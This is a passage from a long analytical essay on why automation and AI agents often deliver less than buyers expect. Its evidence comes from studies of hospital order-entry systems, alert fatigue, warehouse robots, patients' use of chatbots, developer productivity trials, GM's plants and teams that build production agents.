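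| Situation | Minutes of human work | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 420 | – |
| Software handles the routine requests | 150 | 64% |
| Exceptions also take longer, 20 minutes each | 200 | 52% |
| Worker also spends a minute checking each routine request | 290 | 31% |

A 31% saving may well justify the purchase, but it is about a third of what a buyer might expect from the 90% figure.

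### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the remaining work gets harder and why checking is so difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave the operator every task that they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

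Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. If a plant that runs around the clock needs a manual takeover once every 1,000 hours, and five operators share the shifts, each takes over less than twice a year on average. Takeovers are also harder than ordinary operation, because something has already gone wrong.

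The operator also lacks recent knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

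Companies often install a computer because it makes decisions faster or better than a person. The person then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

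She also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the process by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A buyer who judges a system in its first year may therefore be testing it with more skilled supervisors than it will have later.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on earlier experiments, so it can't show how often these problems occur or how much they cost. The experiments had mixed results. In one, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better by hand on a simple control task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation seems to help more when the operator is busy.

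### New kinds of medication error

Automation can also create new work and new errors. Electronic order entry roughly halved medication errors in the studies that Nuckols and colleagues pooled, but a study in an American teaching hospital found that it also made new errors possible.

*Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Koppel, 2005) summarises a study conducted between 2002 and 2004. Koppel and his colleagues interviewed doctors, nurses, pharmacists and IT managers, held focus groups and followed staff as they worked. They used what they learned to survey junior doctors about the previous three months, and 261 of 291 completed the survey.

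The researchers identified 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. Some arose because information was missing or scattered across several computer systems, and others because the screens did not suit the way people worked. The survey showed how often doctors met some of these problems:

| Problem | At least once in three months | Daily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misjudging a dose from the units on the screen | 73–82% | 10–14% |
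| Seeing an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotics | 83% | 13% |
| Being unsure which drugs a patient was taking | 72% | 23% |
| Having trouble identifying the patient they were ordering for | 55% | 10% |

The dosing errors happened because the system listed drugs in the units the pharmacy stocked. Doctors who rarely prescribed a drug mistook the listed amount for a guide to its usual or smallest effective dose.

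The gaps in antibiotic treatment came from using paper and software together. Doctors had to get a specialist's approval for certain antibiotics and renew it after three days. The reminder to renew was a sticker in the patient's paper chart, but doctors now ordered drugs on a computer, which didn't show it.

Critics quickly objected that the study covered a single hospital and a system dating from the late 1960s, as American Medical News (2005) reported. AHRQ, the US government health agency that had supported the research, also warned that the findings might not apply across the industry. These are good reasons not to apply the percentages to other hospitals, but they are weaker objections to the mechanisms, since a new system could also show a misleading list of doses.

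A more serious limitation is that Koppel and his colleagues relied largely on doctors' own reports. They did not compare the system with paper ordering, or count injuries and deaths. Their findings don't rule out a large overall benefit. If a hospital has 100 medication errors a month, and order entry prevents 60 of them but causes ten new ones, errors fall by half. But a hospital that tracks only the total may never look for the ten new ones. Koppel recommended that hospitals keep observing and interviewing staff after installation, and fix faults quickly.

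### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software can also warn doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, but doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and estimated that doctors overrode 90% of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the rate at 80%, with individual results between 55% and 96%.

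An override can be appropriate, since the doctor may already know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient. Estimates of the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients. The override rates therefore show that many alerts take up doctors' time without changing the prescription, but they don't show how many patients come to harm.

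The usual explanation is alert fatigue, meaning that people stop responding when they get too many alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. The typical clinician also received almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of those.

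Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, every reminder from the fourth on reduces the total number a clinician accepts. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate drops to 14%, and the clinician acts on only 0.56. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than changing the number of reminders, so the extra reminders may not have caused the whole difference.

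Clinicians who received a larger share of repeated reminders accepted fewer reminders. Over a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, so removing repeats looks like a sensible first step. Growing used to an alert did not seem to be the problem, since acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall steadily over time, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

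The timing of alerts may also matter. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that staff open a patient's chart with a specific goal, so an unrelated alert at that moment is not a priority.

The employee who approves an agent's refunds may develop similar habits. If 199 refunds in 200 are correct, approving them without reading almost always gives the right result and is much faster.

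### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, mobile robots bring shelves of goods to workers, who stand at a station and pick the items customers have ordered. This removes much of the walking and lifting from the workers' job, and they do more picking.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that severe injuries were 40% lower with robots and non-severe injuries were 77% higher. The data came from more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were those that made an employee miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no absence.

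Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. In Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020), a reporter said that workers who walked between shelves had to pick around 100 items an hour, while those at robotic stations had to pick as many as 400. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that workers at robotic sites found the job less physically exhausting but more repetitive, and some described burnout. Non-severe injuries increased especially sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

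Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how common each kind was at the start. A warehouse with 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year would go to 60 severe and 177 non-severe, an 18% increase in the total. A warehouse that started with fewer than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones would have fewer injuries overall. A company that counts only injuries causing absence would report a 40% fall in both cases.

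Whether injuries rise or fall can also depend on whether they are counted per worker or per item. If each worker picks twice as many items and has 18% more injuries, injuries per item fall by about 40%. The company may reasonably call this progress, even though each worker gets hurt more often.

Simpler comparisons of robotic and conventional warehouses contradict each other. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported by Engadget, found that the rate of serious injuries was 50% higher at robotic sites between 2016 and 2019. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and of injuries that caused absence in 2022. The two comparisons cover different years and may define serious injuries differently. Robotic sites may also differ from older ones in size, location or the goods they handle. Burtch and colleagues compared changes as well as levels, which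 should remove lasting differences of this kind, so their result is probably the better guide to the robots' effect during those years.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Sometimes the only human work that remains is describing a problem and understanding the answer. A randomised study led from Oxford shows that much performance can still be lost at those steps.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (Nature Medicine, February 2026), describes an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants received medical scenarios written by doctors and had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such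 as an internet search.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

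The transcripts show where the correct answers went missing:

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

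The second drop occurred because participants did not pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

Neither of the usual inexpensive tests, exam questions and simulated users, would have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores were also unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

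The study has important limits. It tested models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. The participants were not ill and worked from scripted cases. Someone with a terrible headache might describe it more fully than a person reading about one, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

Researchers have since addressed part of the problem by testing newer models on messages written the way patients write. In an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but it had to choose a lettered answer and could not ask questions, so the test differed greatly from normal use. In response, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) compared exam-style questions with ordinary patient messages, testing five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios.

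*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests of LLMs begin after somebody has turned the patient's complaint into a tidy case, which doctors do by asking questions. In an older study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made after the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper tested whether newer models asked key questions first and corrected unsafe plans, with and without a short instruction on handling such patients.

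A model that asks better questions could recover many of the symptoms that participants left out in the Oxford study. But these newer tests measured only how models respond to messages, so they can't show whether the second drop, between the model's replies and what people conclude from them, has become smaller.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Patients are amateurs at diagnosis, but even people who know their work well can misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, a group of software developers were badly wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

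*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

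The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. At these rates, a job that takes two hours without AI would take almost two hours and 23 minutes with it, but the developers would think they had finished in about an hour and 36 minutes.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date, because both the tools and the developers' experience with them have changed. The estimate was also very uncertain at the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals still included a small slowdown.

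METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than measured, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven. The true saving is 15%. If the developer holds back the three tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show no saving.

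METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Developers also often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

The first trial's finding about self-assessment has not become outdated in the same way. If a buyer asks employees whether an agent saves time, their answers may be sincere but far from accurate.

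### Engineers who program industrial robots

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, October 2026) is a small study of agents in a more specialised job, done with AKE Technologies, which programs industrial robots for manufacturers. Four experienced engineers spent two days, eight weeks apart, on six types of task from their normal work, such as finding errors in a program or reversing a robot's path. On the first day they did half of the tasks with an agent and half without. On the second day they did new versions of the tasks and switched which half they did with the agent. One engineer missed the second day.

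The engineers finished four of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, and 14 of 21 without it. Their manager also rated the agent-assisted solutions lower on average, though he knew which ones they were. The exception was a very repetitive task, writing movements between every pair of positions in a set, where the agent's results were about as good as the engineers' own, or better.

When they worked without the agent, the engineers complained about adapting copied code and searching for information. Using it replaced those problems with new ones, because they had to explain the task, check the results and correct the agent's errors. They asked it to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it sometimes responded by regenerating a whole section of the program. In long conversations, it moved away from earlier solutions that had been right. It also had no access to the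 simulation in which the engineers normally watch the robot move.

These results are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. AKE could not send its customers' data to an outside service, so the agent used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model that could run on the company's own server. But many small manufacturers face the same restriction. Four engineers are also too few for a general estimate, and they were still learning. On the second day, only the engineer who used AI most often finished a task with the agent.

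Between the two days, the researchers gave the agent automatic access to the programming manual. Violations of the company's coding standards in the agent-assisted work fell from 25 to 16, but fewer engineers took part on the second day. The share of tasks finished with the agent did not improve.

The researchers had expected better because their earlier study had shown that a language model could perform key steps of three of the six tasks when given carefully written instructions. The agent did worst on those three tasks. Fares and Herbold suggest that success on small, isolated changes may not carry over to a job that combines many of them, or that the agent can do the work but not faster than an experienced engineer.

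## The same equipment gave different results at different sites

The trial at AKE can't show whether the engineers did badly because of the agent or because of how one company had set it up. To separate a machine's effects from those of its setting, researchers need to compare sites that installed the same machine, or sites that installed different machines but are otherwise alike. Few such comparisons exist, and all are imperfect. One of the best covers three American children's hospitals that bought order-entry software from the same vendor, Cerner. After installation, the death rate rose at one hospital, barely changed at another and fell at the third.

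### Order entry in three children's hospitals

On average, order entry has roughly halved medication errors, and doctors at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh expected it to reduce deaths too. The hospital switched over within six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care in the 13 months before the switch and the five months after it. Before the switch, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%), compared with 36 of 548 afterwards (6.6%), about 21 more deaths than expected at the earlier rate. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, they estimated that the odds of death had more than tripled (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6 times).

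Some of these children needed drugs within minutes, and the new procedure was slow. Doctors had previously written orders while a child was still on the way. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) explains that they now had to wait until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. A nurse then had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to process it before the nurse could get the drug. Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, says in Relias Media's *Study* that an order for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, and that doctors could not add another while the pharmacist had the record open.

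According to an expert commentary summarised in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011), a single order took one to two minutes. At that rate, eight orders would keep a doctor at the screen for 8 to 16 minutes. A wireless network that slowed down at busy times was also to blame, according to the commentary.

An earlier study at the same hospital had found fewer drug injuries with the new system, according to The Hospitalist. Both results can be true because checking every dose protects most patients but causes a delay that can kill a child who needs the drug immediately.

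Seattle Children's Hospital introduced the same system in 2003, after its leaders had gone through Pittsburgh's problems with their counterparts there. According to a summary of Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, Seattle made these changes:

- it prepared order sets, ready-made groups of orders for common situations, and found other ways to make entering orders faster;
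- it let staff obtain drugs outside the system in an emergency;
- it told doctors and nurses to keep talking to each other face to face.

The third hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, started in November 2007. It was also a Cerner customer but customised the product heavily, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013).

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Packard |
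| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients studied | Transfers from other hospitals | Intensive care | Almost all inpatients |
| Months studied after the switch | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Death rate before | 2.8% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Death rate after | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

Seattle's small fall could easily be due to chance. Packard's fall was 20% after adjustment, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true improvement may have been tiny.

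Packard had spent 18 months planning. In Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010), Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, says staff ran the system alongside the paper process before relying on it. They also prepared about 300 order sets and switched off most alerts. Doctors got warnings about doses, while warnings about drug interactions went only to pharmacists. For six months, Packard could not register premature, critically ill babies fast enough, so it left their orders on paper. The product had a similar weakness in Pittsburgh, but only Packard kept its most urgent patients off the system.

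### What the hospital comparison can prove

Han and colleagues acknowledged that their follow-up was short and covered only transferred children, and that a before-and-after study can't establish cause. The five months after the switch also ran from October to March, so winter illness might have raised the death rate. However, the rate was still higher than in the same five months before the switch.

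The short follow-up is a more serious problem. Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation that the whole increase came from the first three months. According to the same article, Pittsburgh's staff later found the causes and reversed the increase. Five months of data would therefore exaggerate the system's lasting effect.

Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, objected that order entry was only one of five changes the hospital had made at once. It had also banned orders before registration, moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, had doctors write orders away from nurses, and changed staff roles. This is a good reason not to blame the software alone, but a hospital that buys order entry has to change its procedures somehow, and a buyer cares about the combined effect.

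The fall in deaths at Packard may also have had other causes. The hospital introduced rapid response teams, changed intensive care staffing and started a nursing residency over the same period, and Longhurst stresses in Lucile Packard Children's Hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) that the result is only a correlation. Medication injuries did not fall significantly. If the system did save lives, it may have done so by speeding up care, since the time from ordering an urgent drug to giving it improved by 20%. Longhurst also says in HealthExec's *AMDIS* that line-related bloodstream infections rose in the newborn unit around the system's launch, perhaps because staff were paying more attention to training than to hand hygiene.

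The three hospitals also studied different patients. *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) called the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because of their design and implementation. Packard's hospital-wide death rate could in principle hide a sharp rise in deaths among transferred children, but a rise as large as Pittsburgh's would probably have shown. Packard discharged about 4,800 patients in an average five months after the switch, and about 1% of patients had been dying before it. Another 21 deaths would therefore have raised the overall rate by more than 40%.

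Longhurst concludes that results depend on the implementation, not the software. He cites tests with simulated orders at 62 hospitals, in which the six best performers used six different vendors and some of those vendors also supplied the worst performers. This shows that a hospital can do well or badly with the same product, but it doesn't rule out faults in the products. Longhurst also says that hospitals have to set tens of thousands of preferences in these systems, which makes them easy to install badly.

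The result also depends on what the system replaces. Al-Dorzi and colleagues compared 1,638 patients before order entry with 898 after it, in an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh that used another vendor's product. The adjusted odds of death in the unit were practically unchanged, at 0.98 times the earlier odds (0.7 to 1.3). Al-Dorzi and colleagues suggest there was less to gain because the unit already had good paper order sets and mostly converted them to electronic form.

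### Hamtramck and NUMMI

GM's car plants allow a different kind of comparison, between a highly automated plant and one that relied more on how people worked. The automated plant, Hamtramck in Detroit, opened in 1985. According to the University of Texas, it cost $500 million and had 50 automated guided vehicles in addition to its 260 robots. GM planned to make 60 luxury cars an hour there, according to the Los Angeles Times.

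The famous story that Hamtramck's robots painted each other instead of the cars comes from *Rude Awakening*, by the car industry analyst Maryann Keller. According to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, Keller also reported that the line stopped for hours while technicians looked for software bugs, and that computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. The stoppages probably cost far more than the paint. According to an account from the University of Texas at Austin, based on a 1991 article, the plant was still running at half its capacity a year after it opened. That would be 30 fewer cars an hour than planned.

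The other plant was NUMMI, a joint venture between GM and Toyota in Fremont, California. It took over what had been one of GM's least productive factories, which GM had closed in 1982. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) reports that unexcused absence there had often exceeded 20% and that workers had over 1,000 unresolved grievances. Toyota took charge of production and rehired the union's entire leadership. When production began, 99% of the assembly workers were former employees of the GM plant. NUMMI later reached productivity and quality comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan.

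University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons* says that Toyota simplified NUMMI's job classifications, organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, rather than making NUMMI a high-tech plant like Hamtramck. Helper and Henderson write that a worker on a GM line repeated one task every 60 seconds and left defects to inspectors at the end, while a Toyota worker learned six to eight jobs and was expected to catch defects and help find their causes. More automation would have given workers more equipment to break in the old days, when, as one NUMMI worker recalled, people would sometimes sabotage the equipment so that they could drink coffee while the repair crew fixed it.

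NUMMI is best compared with the old Fremont plant rather than Hamtramck, because the building, the union and most of the workers were the same. The comparison is still imperfect because the car was different, Toyota modelled the plant closely on one of its own, and workers who had lost their jobs may have been readier to cooperate.

In a 1986 study, John Krafcik of MIT compared NUMMI with the old Fremont plant, a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant, correcting for differences between them (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012). Even after such corrections, Framingham needed nearly twice as many hours per car as Takaoka, according to Helper and Henderson. A separate comparison in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* put NUMMI at 21 hours per car.

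Krafcik's study did not include Hamtramck, whose luxury cars probably took more work to build than NUMMI's small ones. *Failure Reasons* says only that NUMMI was as productive as GM's high-tech plants. This shows that GM could have raised productivity without so many robots, but not that the robots made Hamtramck less productive.

Hamtramck also recovered. IndustryWeek, which gave the plant an award in 1991, reports that defects per car fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991 and that productivity rose by 65%. If the plant did start from half its capacity and kept the same number of workers, it would have reached about 50 cars an hour, still short of the planned 60. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, said that removing unproven and misapplied technology had helped, but he gave most of the credit to employee involvement. When assembly workers reviewed the designs of two new Cadillacs, the company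 made almost 300 changes. Engineers also redesigned the cars to be easier to build, which would have helped with or without robots. They cut the number of fasteners in one model's bumpers from 217 to 34.

GM found it hard to spread NUMMI's methods to other plants. Helper and Henderson quote Jeffrey Liker, a consultant to GM, who said a vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager knew it was hopeless, because he couldn't photograph employees' motivation or their relations with management. GM took more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently.

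### How much GM spent

Accounts of GM's automation often put its cost at about $45 billion, but they differ on what that figure covers. Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business says the money went to automated factories. Helper and Henderson, citing Keller, say GM spent over $45 billion on "acquisitions and automation" between 1980 and 1985. GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 "on the automotive business".

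Smith's description is the broadest and probably the most accurate, since he had the accounts. Spending on a car business includes ordinary buildings and tools for new models, which are needed with or without robots. At Hamtramck's price, $45 billion would have paid for 90 such plants, far more than GM built. The Tuck School also gives yearly figures for new technology and automation of $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. These total $25 billion, though they may include some ordinary investment too. So the $45 billion is best treated as an upper limit on what GM spent on automation in those years.

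### Flexible machines in the United States and Japan

In 1986 Ramchandran Jaikumar compared flexible manufacturing systems, the linked machine tools that Boer and colleagues studied in Europe, in the United States and Japan. Adler (1991), in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, cites his main results:

| | United States | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to get a system running | 2.5–3 years | 1.25–1.75 years |
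| Labour to get it running | 25,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Different parts a typical system made | 10 | 93 |

American firms therefore spent about 2,500 hours of development work on each kind of part, while Japanese firms spent about 65. The difference in variety matters because these systems are meant to be flexible. A factory that makes only ten kinds of part might do as well with simpler machines, and when orders for those ten run low, an expensive system stands idle.

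Adler thought the main cause was management. American firms tended to treat a new system as finished once they had installed it, and discouraged or even banned later changes. Japanese firms kept adjusting theirs. Two in three Japanese employees submitted suggestions for improvement, compared with 8% of American workers. Adler also cited figures showing Japan had three times as many robots as the United States, so its engineers probably had more practice.

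Jaikumar's comparison is less closely matched than the one between the three hospitals, because the firms had the same type of equipment but not the same product. Some American firms may also have bought their systems to make a few kinds of parts in large numbers. But that would not easily explain why the American systems took four times as much labour to get running, since a system that makes fewer kinds of parts should need less programming.

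### Telling a dip from a failure

Two sites can also seem to get different results because researchers measured them at different times. The Pittsburgh study ended after five months and the Packard study after 18. The Hamtramck plant was much worse in 1986 than in 1991.

Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, like the letter J. When a firm installs a new system, its employees spend time training, rewriting procedures and running the old process alongside the new one. That time is an investment, but the firm's accounts include the wages as a cost and leave out the skills and procedures gained, so measured productivity falls. Later, the firm benefits from those skills and procedures without paying for them again, and measured productivity rises.

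Suppose a factory makes 100 units a week and installs a system that cuts output to 80 in the first week. Output then grows by two units a week, levelling off at 120 if the installation succeeds and at 90 if it fails.

| Week | Successful installation | Failed installation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 |
| 11 | 100 | 90 |
| 21 | 120 | 90 |

For the first six weeks, the output figures are identical. The successful factory is back to its old rate in week 11, but by then it has lost 110 units, and it doesn't make them up until week 21.

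Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein found a similar pattern in American hospitals between 2008 and 2013 (*Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, 2018). According to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018), they measured 30-day death rates for 15 common conditions among patients aged 65 or over at 3,249 hospitals. Death rates were 0.11 percentage points higher for each electronic function a hospital had at the start. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year. Each newly adopted function was associated with a further fall of 0.21 points a year.

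At those rates, a function would stop being harmful after about 15 months. This estimate uses the initial increase of 0.11 points given in the study's abstract. UCSF's article gives 0.011 points, which would shorten the harmful period to about six weeks. The evidence for the initial increase is also weaker than the evidence for the later improvement, because it compares different hospitals. The early adopters were often large or teaching hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. The later improvement came mainly from smaller and non-teaching hospitals.

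A vendor can describe almost any bad result as a temporary dip, so a buyer needs a way to check. The most useful evidence is usually the cause of the losses. Slowness caused by unfamiliar screens should fade with practice. But practice would not have let Pittsburgh's doctors enter orders for a child whom nobody had registered, because the procedure itself had to change.

It also helps to track a measure that shows problems quickly. Only about three transferred children a month died in Pittsburgh before the switch, so a single month's deaths are weak evidence of a change. A hospital gives so many drugs that the time between ordering and giving them can show a problem within days. Packard's board followed 32 indicators, including the death rate.

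Before installation, the buyer should also set a deadline for output to recover, preferably based on how long the same system took to recover elsewhere. Denver's baggage system still broke down regularly after ten years, which is too long to be a temporary dip. If output recovers, somebody should check whether the automation is still doing the work. Hamtramck and Tesla both improved partly by removing some machines, so a recovery doesn't always mean the equipment succeeded.

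### How teams build working agents

Many companies build their AI agents on the same few models, so differences between their results must come partly from what they build around the model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how teams do this. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in pilots, some with hundreds of users and some with more than a million a day.

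Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used commercial models whose developers keep the parameters private, and 14 did no further training of their own. Sixteen laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of relying on the model to plan the work. For example, an agent that helps doctors obtain insurance approval always checks the patient's coverage, then the medical need for the treatment, then the risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order.

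The agents also worked on their own for only short stretches. In the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Teams limited the damage from mistakes in other ways. One agent diagnoses software incidents and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Others make changes only in an isolated copy, where automatic checks run before any change reaches the live system. Just over half of the surveyed agents served their company's own employees, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer.

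Of the 31 survey respondents who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% used human reviewers, and about half had another language model judge the output, often together with a person. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams used no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Some teams also kept old models running after an upgrade, because a newer model could break a process built around the old one's behavior.

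The people who built these agents said the agents did useful work. Some interviewed teams said their agents were ten times as fast as people, even though the agents took minutes to respond. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, and 83% of that group preferred the agent. METR's trial with software developers is a reason to treat such judgements cautiously.

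Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, so they can't show that short runs and fixed sequences made those agents succeed. Teams whose agents failed may have used the same restrictions. The sample also leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks and companies in the Americas. A company could test the effect of short runs by giving the same agent the same work with and without a ten-step limit, and counting the errors and the hours employees spend checking the output.

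The exact limits may already be out of date, because the teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer agents can work reliably for much longer. But many of the teams limited their agents because they had no quick way to check the work automatically, and that problem may last longer. When an AI agent handles insurance, its mistake may come to light only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic tests.

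## When volume and running costs differ from the plan

The same machine can pay for itself at one site and lose money at another simply because the second site has less work for it. An automated warehouse is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run. Its owner pays most of the bill however many orders arrive, so the cost of each order depends on the volume:

cost per order = fixed cost a year / orders a year + running cost per order

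Suppose an automated grocery warehouse has fixed costs of $30 million a year for the building, the equipment and the vendor's fees, plus $4 for each order. The grocer plans for 5 million orders a year. Picking by hand would cost $12 per order.

| Orders a year | Fixed cost per order | Total cost per order | Compared with picking by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | $6 | $10 | saves $10 million a year |
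| 3.75 million | $8 | $12 | no difference |
| 2 million | $15 | $19 | loses $14 million a year |

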